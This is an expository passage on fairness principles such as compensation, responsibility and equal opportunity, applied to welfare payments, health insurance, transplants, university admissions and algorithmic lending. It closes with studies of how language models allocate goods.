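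Suppose two people prefer to stay at home, where one produces £10,000 worth of goods a year and the other produces nothing. Two others prefer jobs, and one can earn £40,000 a year while the other cannot earn anything. Compensating for unequal abilities means giving the less able person in the first pair £5,000 from the other, and the less able person in the second pair £20,000. Society has no reason to redistribute between the pairs, because it holds people responsible for preferring home or work. The person who can produce nothing at home therefore gets £15,000 less than the person who can earn nothing in a job.

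Germain applied this reasoning to 29 rich countries, all of which except Spain refused social assistance to able-bodied people who were not looking for work. He estimated that governments would on average have to at least triple their support for people in the labour market before giving any money to people outside it would improve welfare. This result does not depend on whether a basic income discourages work.

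Germain's conclusion depends heavily on treating the decision to stay at home as a preference. As an exception, Germain allows that a basic income might be justified because checks on whether people are looking for work may humiliate them, but only if a government would pay around three times its present safety net to spare them the stigma. The model is harder to apply to carers who want a job but cannot find anyone to take over from them, since they are hardly at home by preference.

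Germany has tested a basic income, and the Austrian town of Marienthal has tested a job guarantee. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) treats recipients' autonomy as central to judging how such programmes affect their welfare, which is close to Fleurbaey's later view. Researchers can use a trial to measure whether people gain more control over their lives, but not to decide how to weigh Umar's claim against Tara's.

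Aiming for equal social outcomes would make the reference wage less important. Society would let Tara and Umar choose between leisure and income, but would guarantee both the functionings on its list. This looks more like free public services than a basic income. If shelter was on the list and a grant of £4,000 did not cover Umar's rent, his dislike of work would not justify leaving him homeless. The government could house him directly and still let Tara have a much larger income.

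### Paying for older and sicker patients

Many countries require health insurers to charge all their members the same premium, so that old and sick people don't pay more. An insurer then loses money on expensive patients and has a reason to avoid them. Governments respond with *risk adjustment*, which moves money to insurers whose members need more care. It is hard to design these payments so that they cover the care members need but not wasteful spending.

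Schokkaert and Van de Voorde (2007), in *Direct versus indirect standardization in risk adjustment*, treat patients' age and illness as circumstances and the insurer's efficiency as its responsibility. The same method works for regions that run their own health services. Suppose care costs £100 a head in a region with a young population and no waste. An old population adds £50, wasteful management adds £30, and having both adds another £20, because unnecessary tests and hospital stays happen more often when the population is older.

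| Region | Cost | Conditional equality: payment → cost left | Egalitarian equivalence: payment → cost left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, careful | £100 | £0 → £100 | £0 → £100 |
| Old, careful | £150 | £50 → £100 | £50 → £100 |
| Young, wasteful | £130 | £0 → £130 | £0 → £130 |
| Old, wasteful | £200 | £50 → £150 | £70 → £130 |

Under conditional equality, with no waste as the reference, a region with an old population receives £50 a head however well it manages its money. The wasteful old region must therefore find £20 a head more than the wasteful young one. Under egalitarian equivalence, with a young population as the reference, the wasteful old region receives £70 a head, which leaves the two wasteful regions with equal remaining costs. If the four regions are the same size and share the bill equally, each contributes £25 a head under conditional equality and £30 under egalitarian equivalence,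 so under egalitarian equivalence the careful regions help pay for waste.

The rules also create different incentives. If the wasteful old region became efficient, its costs would fall by £50. It would keep the whole saving under conditional equality but only £30 under egalitarian equivalence, because its payment would fall by £20. If the rows represent insurers' patients, however, conditional equality leaves a wasteful insurer £20 worse off for each old patient than for each young one, so it still has a reason to avoid old people. If the combination of age and waste did not add an extra £20 to costs, both rules would give the same payments and neither problem would arise.

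Schokkaert and Van de Voorde found that almost every existing scheme worked like conditional equality. Their examples, from 2007, were Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Israel and the American Medicare programme. Only a scheme proposed in Ireland, which based payments on each insurer's own costs, worked like egalitarian equivalence. Its supporters claimed that it would encourage efficiency, but Schokkaert and Van de Voorde rejected this.

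In practice, schemes usually base payments on the average cost of each group of patients. In the example, old people cost £175 on average and young people £115, so the payment for an old person would be £60 higher. Careful insurers would then make £10 more on an old patient than on a young one, while wasteful insurers would make £10 less. Some selection might do good if it moved old people to the careful insurers.

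In a survey by Schokkaert and Devooght, which Fleurbaey and Maniquet summarise, respondents also tended to prefer conditional equality's kind of fairness in health care. The survey described patients who differed in medical need and in whether they chose an expensive doctor. When the expensive doctor made each illness costlier to treat, respondents tended to favour equal payments for equal needs, even though this left compensation incomplete. They followed neither principle as closely when asked about income.

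Similar rules exist for sharing tax revenue between regions. Cappelen and Tungodden treat a region's tax base as a circumstance and its tax rate as its responsibility. Suppose one region has a tax base of £100 million and another has £200 million. A *foundation grant*, which resembles conditional equality, uses a reference tax rate. If that rate is 10 per cent, the poorer region receives £10 million more than the richer one, whatever rate it sets. A *power equalisation grant*, which resembles egalitarian equivalence, tops up the poorer region's revenue to what its own tax rate would raise from the richer region's base. This adds £5 million at a rate of 5 per cent and £20 million at 20 per cent.

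Holding a region or an insurer responsible is different from holding a patient responsible. Members of a wasteful insurer pay higher premiums but can often switch. Old people in a wasteful region did not choose its managers and may be too ill to move, yet conditional equality could leave their hospital £20 a head short. Someone who wanted an equal social outcome would compare the patients' health and would not accept bad management as a reason for worse health. The government could pay the full £70 and replace the managers.

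### Patients whose conduct made them ill

Health systems sometimes hold patients responsible for their own health. *A Framework for Luck Egalitarianism in Health and Healthcare* notes that policy discussions often refer to personal responsibility, though several writers doubt that luck egalitarianism should guide medical decisions. The objection that it is too harsh is strongest where denying patients treatment means death, as it often does with liver transplants.

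Many transplant programmes have required people with alcohol-related liver disease to stop drinking for six months before receiving a liver. Doctors defend the wait mainly on medical grounds, since some livers recover without surgery and sobriety might predict who will relapse. But people with severe alcoholic hepatitis often die before the six months are over. *Early Liver Transplantation for Severe Alcoholic Hepatitis* (Mathurin et al., 2011) reports on 26 patients in France and Belgium who received a liver without the wait. Six months later, 77 per cent were alive, compared with 23 per cent of similar patients who had no transplant. Three of the 26 later started drinking again.

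The hospitals had chosen these patients carefully, partly for their supportive families, so other heavy drinkers might do worse. Still, the result weakens the medical case for making everyone wait. A luck egalitarian could defend the wait for a different reason, that it gives priority to people who did not cause their own illness, but this invites Anderson's objection to officials judging how far patients are to blame. Someone who wanted an equal social outcome would ignore the drinking except where it affected the chance of success. With too few livers for everyone, they would still need another way to choose, such as urgency, expected benefit or a lottery.

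### University admissions

Universities can select applicants by their marks, by marks adjusted for background, or by rank within their school. Suppose the ten pupils from the example about Roemer's ranks are competing for four places at a university. The five from homes like Ana's attend one school, and the five from homes like Carl's attend another.

| Method | From Ana's school | From Carl's school |
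|---|---|---|
| Marks | 88, 80, 76, 70 | None |
| Marks plus 20 for Carl's school | 88, 80, 76 | 58 |
| Top two in each school | 88, 80 | 58, 50 |

Selection by marks gives every place to pupils at Ana's school, including Ana, who studies five hours a week. The best pupil at Carl's school studies nine hours and gets no place. Adding 20 marks to make up for the difference between the homes gives the places to the four pupils who study most, for 14, 10, 9 and 8 hours. Selection by rank gives the last place to a pupil who studies five hours instead of the one who studies eight. Carl doesn't get in by any of the three methods. Roemer could defend selection by rank, while Barry would prefer the adjusted marks, which reward the hours that pupils actually study.

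Many British universities make *contextual offers*, which adjust for background by asking for lower grades from applicants who live in poor areas or attend low-performing schools. Universities can also defend these offers as a way to predict degree results more accurately. England's higher education funding council (2014), in *Differences in Degree Outcomes*, found that state-school students tended to get better degrees than private-school students with the same entry grades. This supports some adjustment even if a university cares only about academic results, but an adjustment chosen to predict degrees may not equal the 20 marks that would make up for the effect of the applicants' homes.

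Texas has used class rank in admissions since the late 1990s, when its Top Ten Percent law began guaranteeing places at the state's public universities to pupils in the top tenth of their high-school class. In *Winners and Losers?*, Black, Denning and Rothstein (2023) studied access to the University of Texas at Austin, the most selective of these universities. Pupils who gained access under the law became more likely to attend college and graduate, and there was some evidence that they later earned more. Those who lost access did not become less likely to graduate and did not earn less.

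California introduced a similar policy in 2001 for the top 4 per cent of students at each school. In *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity*, Bleemer (2021) compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off. The policy brought students from weaker schools into selective campuses, where most of their classmates had much higher test scores. Attending these campuses still raised their chance of graduating within five years by about 30 percentage points. Neither study supports the fear that such students would do better at a less demanding university.

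A school is only a rough substitute for one of Roemer's types. If Ana moved to Carl's school and kept her mark of 70, she would be top of the class and certain of a place, although her home would help her as much as before. A poor pupil who got into Ana's school could rank near the bottom. Selection by rank also achieves less where schools are socially mixed, because pupils from homes like Ana's can take most of the top ranks in every school.

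None of the three methods would produce an equal social outcome, because university places are scarce. A society that wanted one would equalise something earlier and less scarce, such as children's reading and mathematics skills at sixteen, and would have to keep helping those who were still behind, whether or not they had tried. This could require very unequal spending. Roemer calculated how the United States should divide its school budget to equalise opportunities for earnings, with race as the only circumstance. Fleurbaey and Maniquet report that his answer was about ten times as much for each black pupil as for each white one.

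## What do these principles imply when an algorithm allocates?

Banks, courts, hospitals and job centres use algorithms to help decide who gets what. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) divides these decisions into two steps. In the *prediction step*, a program uses past cases to estimate an unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. In the *decision step*, a rule turns the estimates into an allocation. A bank might lend to everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 80 per cent, or rank the applicants and lend from the top until the money runs out.

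Computer scientists have proposed many tests of whether the result is fair to different groups. Simply deleting people's group from the data rarely works because other details, such as a postcode, often reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, therefore look at the decisions themselves. Let D = 1 if someone gets a loan, Y = 1 if they would repay it, and G be their group. Three common tests are:

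- *Statistical parity:* the same share of each group gets a loan, so P(D = 1 | G) is the same for every group.
- *Equality of opportunity*, as Hardt and colleagues define it: the same share of each group's repayers gets a loan, so P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) is the same.
- *Equal predictive value:* the same share of each group's borrowers would repay, and so would the same share of each group's rejected applicants, so P(Y = 1 | D, G) is the same.

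Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter test, *equalized odds*, which also requires equal lending rates among people who would default. Their "equality of opportunity" is much narrower than the ideal philosophers debate under that name, because it takes people's qualifications at the time of the decision as given, regardless of how they got them.

### Seventy-two loans

Suppose a lender has enough money for 72 loans, and 100 people apply from each of two neighbourhoods, Hillside and Riverside. Sixty of the Hillside applicants and 30 of the Riverside applicants would repay, and the lender can predict perfectly which ones.

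Under Hardt and colleagues' test, the 90 repayers have an equal claim to the 72 loans, so 80 per cent of the repayers in each neighbourhood get one, which is 48 in Hillside and 24 in Riverside. Statistical parity gives each neighbourhood 36 loans, and since Riverside has only 30 repayers, at least six loans go to people who will default. The number could be much higher, because statistical parity does not require the lender to choose carefully. A lender who picked 36 Riverside applicants at random would still satisfy it, though only about 11 of them would repay.

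Hillside gets roughly 53 loans and Riverside roughly 19 under equal predictive value. All the borrowers repay, and about 14 per cent of the rejected applicants in each neighbourhood would have repaid.

Suppose that repayment depends on where people grew up and how carefully they manage money. Roemer ranks people's effort within each group, so the top 36 per cent of applicants in each neighbourhood get loans, which is 36 loans each. The applicants ranked 31st to 36th in Riverside will default, but by Roemer's measure they have tried as hard as the applicants with the same ranks in Hillside, who will repay.

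The tests therefore differ in what they treat as a person's responsibility. Under Hardt and colleagues' test, people are responsible for whether they repay, whatever the cause. Roemer holds people responsible only for their rank. Statistical parity gives no weight to any difference between the neighbourhoods.

However, a loan may not benefit someone who cannot repay it. Suppose borrowers end up £1,000 better off for each loan they repay and £1,000 worse off for each default. Each cell in the table gives the figure for Hillside, then for Riverside.

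| Rule | Loans | Share of repayers who get a loan | Borrowers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, choosing repayers first | 36, 36 | 60%, 100% | £36,000, £24,000 |
| Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity | 48, 24 | 80%, 80% | £48,000, £24,000 |
| Equal predictive value (rounded) | 53, 19 | 88%, 63% | £53,000, £19,000 |
| Largest gain for the worse-off neighbourhood | 42, 30 | 70%, 100% | £42,000, £30,000 |

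Compared with Hardt and colleagues' rule, statistical parity costs Hillside £12,000 and gains Riverside nothing, because the losses from the six defaults cancel the gains from six more repaid loans. If the outcome were people's financial gain instead of whether they got a loan, Roemer's rule would select the last row, with 42 loans for Hillside and 30 for Riverside, and so would Van de gaer's rule, which uses each group's average. A programmer applying either theory therefore has to decide what counts as the outcome before choosing a test.

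### When predictions are imperfect

Suppose the lender now has a cruder program and enough money for 100 loans. The program can only sort people into a high band, where 70 per cent repay, and a low band, where 20 per cent do. These rates hold in both neighbourhoods, but the high band contains 80 people from Hillside and only 20 from Riverside.

If everyone in the high band gets a loan, the predictive values are equal, but 56 of Hillside's 60 repayers get loans, compared with 14 of Riverside's 30. To give repayers in both neighbourhoods the same chance, the lender would have to make about 55 loans in Hillside and 45 in Riverside, and choose some of the Riverside borrowers by lottery from the low band. About 57 people would then repay instead of 70.

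Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the lender bearing this cost, because it gives the lender a reason to collect better information about people in Riverside. But a lender free to leave the market might stop lending there instead.

Several researchers have proved that equal predictive value and equalized odds generally conflict in this way. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues argue in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) that the conflict is less alarming than it sounds, because the tests rest on different moral assumptions and usually at most one set is acceptable in a given case.

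### The theory behind each test

Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as *u* = *a* − *d*, where *a* is the benefit the person actually gets and *d* is the benefit they should get, given only the characteristics for which society holds them accountable. In their version of Rawls's view, people with the same *d* should have the same prospects of *u*, whatever their circumstances. In their version of luck egalitarianism, which follows Roemer, the same should hold for people whose *d* has the same rank within their own group.

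The two versions differ in the same way as comparing Carl with pupils from Ana's type by hours of study or by rank.

Each fairness test then follows from a choice of *a* and *d*:

| Test | Actual benefit, *a* | Deserved benefit, *d* | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The predicted result | The same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The predicted result | The true result | Rawlsian |
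| Equal accuracy | The size of the error | The same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equal predictive value | The true result | The predicted result | Luck egalitarian |

Equal accuracy is the hardest of these to defend, because it treats an undeserved loan and an undeserved refusal as the same kind of error.

Equal predictive value treats a prediction as what people are accountable for, which also looks odd at first. Heidari and colleagues compare it to drink-driving law, which punishes equally dangerous drivers equally even though only a few of them crash. They also describe an online course whose students must wait a year if they fail an oral exam. A program predicts from their study habits whether they will pass, to help them decide when to take it. The prediction is useful only if it is right, so students predicted to pass should be equally likely to pass whatever their race.

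The labels in the last column can mislead. Roemer's ranks and equal predictive value both count as luck egalitarian, but they divided the 72 loans very differently. The two coincide only if a yes-or-no prediction captures everything a person is accountable for. Similarly, equalized odds is Rawlsian only if repayment reflects people's talents and willingness to use them. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that true results may be "tainted by past injustices", and leave it to society to decide what people are accountable for.

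They also propose their own measure, the average benefit of the worst-off group. They present it as inspired by Roemer, but it averages within each group before comparing groups, as Van de gaer's rule does. They tested it on crime data from 1,994 American communities. A standard method for equalising errors quickly removed the gaps in errors between mostly white communities and the others, but left the disadvantaged group much worse off than their method did. Since they made up the formulas for how predictions affect each community, the result shows that equalising errors can be bad for a disadvantaged group, but not that it usually is.

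Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, state a more general principle. A decision rule is unfair if, among people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes, the chances of benefit or harm depend on a morally arbitrary trait that matters socially, such as race. The principle can be combined with many views about what justifies unequal outcomes. If repayment justifies them and the benefit is a loan, the principle leads to equalized odds. If the loan is for an urgent repair and need justifies them, people with equal needs should have equal chances of getting a loan.

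This resembles Fleurbaey's compensation principle but is weaker, because groups can have equal chances even when one repayer from Riverside gets a loan and another gets nothing. None of these tests contains a reward principle either. A lender who refused everyone would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds, and equalized odds does not determine how much better repayers should do than defaulters.

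### Qualifications that reflect circumstances

Suppose Riverside would also have 60 repayers if local employers did not discriminate against its residents. Under Hardt and colleagues' test, 80 per cent of each neighbourhood's present repayers would still get a loan. But of the 60 people in each neighbourhood who would repay under fair conditions, 48 would get a loan in Hillside and only 24 in Riverside.

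Hardt and colleagues use a test that, like statistical parity, relies only on the statistics of predictions, results and groups. They prove that no such test can always distinguish between situations with the same statistics but different causes. The figures for Riverside's defaults could be identical whether the cause was discrimination or a taste for risky investments.

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describe a "before" and an "after" problem. Before a competition, privileged people can turn their advantages into qualifications. Afterwards, the winners gain experience that helps them win again. Someone with a bad credit score, meanwhile, gets a more expensive loan, defaults and ends up with a worse score. In banking, women who have been denied promotions later lose fair contests to better-qualified men, which hides the original discrimination.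 Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

An algorithm could try to correct people's records for their circumstances, but Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the effects of effort from those of circumstances. For example, a child from a circus family has a gift for acrobatics and practises hard, the family responds with more training, and the child practises harder still. No one can say how much of the child's skill came from effort and how much from luck. Employers also need people who are actually qualified, even if others would have been qualified in different circumstances. Ranking people within groups avoids having to separate effort from circumstances, but leaves open how to choose between the best candidates from different groups.

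Arif Khan and colleagues would instead use some decisions to give people a chance to develop their abilities. A law firm could require a paralegal certificate, pick by lottery from everyone who has one, and train the people it picks. Khan and colleagues think loans call for a more formal approach because a bank needs to know who will repay. This is sensible advice for a single bank, but it leaves Riverside as it was, so somebody else has to deal with the discrimination.

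An algorithm that tried to reward effort directly would need much more data about people's lives. A lender might have to examine years of a Riverside applicant's spending to learn whether they were careless or merely poor. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) proposes including effort in fairness tests. The researchers used records about criminal defendants, which they kept on a password-protected server, and left out features that could identify anyone. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but do not address Anderson's complaint that it is disrespectful for officials to judge how hard people have tried.

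### Fair predictions and fair distributions

Even a perfect prediction does not determine who should get what. In an example from *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, a university department predicts how influential researchers' future work will be. It could use the same predictions to invite the top 10 per cent to job interviews because they deserve them most, or to offer a support programme to the bottom 10 per cent because they need it most. Beigang likewise treats fair prediction and fair allocation as distinct problems that need different solutions. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue that fairness concerns how decisions affect people's lives, not the predictions themselves.

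*From fair predictions to just decisions?* lists equality, desert, need and efficiency as possible principles for the decision step. They can lead to different allocations even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose two units of some good are available for three people, who start with 1, 6 and 2 and would gain 2, 3 and 4 from a unit. Under efficiency, the units go to the second and third people, which leaves the three with 1, 9 and 6. Under equality of outcome, they go to the first and third, which leaves the three with 3, 6 and 6.

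A test that compares groups does not detect inequality within them, and neither does Phillips's parity between men and women. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) also makes this point. If all 48 Hillside loans went to people with rich parents, the allocation would still pass the test that compares repayers in the two neighbourhoods.

Some recent work builds a principle of distribution into the algorithm from the start. In *policy learning*, a program uses data on how a treatment affected different people to find the rule for assigning it that would maximise some measure of welfare. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews these methods, including one by Terschuur (2025) that can take account of inequality of opportunity. Terschuur's method has a mathematical guarantee about how far the learned rule will fall short of the best one as the data grow. Wienand and colleagues' formula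 for penalising unequal opportunity could serve as the welfare measure, though someone would still have to decide which characteristics count as background.

Other algorithms assign goods such as rooms or school places without predicting anything. *Rawlsian equity* contrasts compensation with three other grounds for a claim: reward, existing rights and fitness to use the good. Seniority rules for offices are a form of reward, and kidney exchanges treat patients as having rights over their donors' kidneys. If the authority cannot tell the applicants apart in any relevant way, none of these three applies and only compensation is left. It then needs no reward principle, because no applicant has a record of effort to reward.

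### Lending over many years

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models a lender whose decisions change who applies later. In each round, some people apply, a learning algorithm accepts or rejects them, and those who repay become richer. If the lender keeps rejecting people from one group, members of that group gradually stop applying. The simulations compare a lender that aims for equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, with one that aims for equal average wealth between men and women.

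The equal-opportunity lender met its target early and then behaved much like one that sought only profit. Between 15 and 26 per cent of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender aimed for equal wealth, nearly everyone got a loan at some point. The best version closed the wealth gap and kept about two thirds of the maximum profit.

The simulation supports the view that a decision that looks fair today can lead to unequal lives later. But its borrowers lose nothing when they default, so generous lending looks safer than it would be for people in Riverside. "Equality of outcome" here also means equal averages for two groups, so individuals could still differ greatly.

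### Language models as allocators

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can divide goods even when no one has specified a principle. Researchers have therefore tried to find out which principles its answers fit.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested did not divide goods the way people prefer and failed to use money to reduce inequality. Some models performed very differently when they chose from a list of divisions instead of producing their own. If the format of a question can change who gets what, a model's answer is weak evidence that it follows a settled principle.

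*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the same questions that 150 people had answered. Each question described four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure and asked one pirate whether their share was acceptable or whether they would swap it for another. The models' answers matched people's in 55 to 67 per cent of cases, and larger models were no closer than smaller ones. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, matched people 61 per cent of the time.

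The models accepted divisions that pass Dworkin's envy test more often than people did, and were much less likely to accept divisions that meet only weaker standards. They almost never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate but leave themselves worse off, though some people did. But the pirates in these stories have no family background and have made no effort, and Han and colleagues did not test need or merit. We therefore cannot infer from the models' preference for envy-free divisions whether they would compensate Ben for his home or reward him for his hours of study.

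Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models distribute tasks among 12 smaller models. They treated each task as a job that benefits the model that gets it. They measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each smaller model received, and efficiency as successes relative to cost. They concluded that most models favour output over equality.

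Shi and colleagues' own comparisons make this less clear. Handing out tasks at random scored 0.82 for equality, while the models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, so the models did create a lot of inequality. But their efficiency was between 35 and 69, compared with 122 for a simple rule that always used the best performers. The best model's overall score, equality multiplied by efficiency, was 30.1, lower than the 36.5 for a rule that gave each task to whichever recipient had received the fewest. These results look more like poor allocation than committed utilitarianism. Limiting the length of the models' answers made the distribution less equal, and adding threats or temptations to the instructions made it more equal.

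In the most realistic test, *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues asked models to compare pairs of homeless households in St. Louis, using their real answers to official questionnaires, and turned the comparisons into rankings. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official vulnerability scores. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than those scores, which were not very good predictors either.

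Models did resemble ordinary people in a simpler exercise. For each of ten pairs of households, the models chose which household would get long-term housing with support and which would get a place in an emergency shelter. An earlier experiment had given 458 people the same choice. Some favoured the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again, and others favoured the one at lower risk. Seeing a computer's risk predictions pushed undecided people towards the lower-risk household. A prediction meant only to inform people can therefore change which principle they follow.

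Newer models may rank households more consistently than those of 2025. Consistency matters because a household whose place changes from one run to the next is in effect in a lottery that nobody decided to hold. Even a perfectly consistent model could rank households by the wrong principle.

### Should the good be rationed at all?

All the tests so far are ways to decide who should get a fixed number of loans, jobs or homes. Someone who wanted an equal social outcome would first ask whether the good is one of the selected functionings, the few basic achievements that society equalises. If it is, society should try to provide it for everyone instead of rationing it by score.

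Shelter was one of Fleurbaey's own examples. Suppose 100 homeless households, 50 from each of two groups, need long-term housing and a city has 40 places. Giving each group 20 places satisfies statistical parity but leaves 60 households homeless. A better algorithm could change which households remain homeless, but reducing their number would require more housing. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) similarly draws on an idea of substantive equality that covers not only individual decisions but also the institutional conditions people need to develop and direct their own lives.

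*From fair predictions to just decisions?* distinguishes natural scarcity, where nobody can increase the supply, from artificial scarcity, where a society could have more of one good by giving up some of another. Picasso paintings are naturally scarce. Housing is scarce mostly because cities spend money and land on other things. So even if the city says it has no money for 60 more homes, the shortage results from a decision about distribution, and testing the algorithm would not evaluate that decision.

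Under a guarantee, the city could still use predictions to find households about to lose their homes, or to decide whom to house first while it builds more. Mistakes would do less harm, because a household that the program wrongly placed 41st would wait longer but would not lose its claim. The city would not need to know whether people had become homeless through carelessness. It would still need to know who was homeless and what help they needed, which some people may not want to reveal.

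A loan is probably not a selected functioning in itself, since many people live well without one. Each of the rules for dividing 72 loans leaves at least 18 of the 90 people who would repay without one, and a public lender could lend to them at little cost. The other 110 applicants would default, so lending to them would not guarantee them any functioning. If some of them wanted the money for rent or medical treatment, an equal social outcome would require society to provide the home or treatment directly. If they wanted it for a holiday, the lender could turn them down, and how hard they had tried to save would be a private matter.
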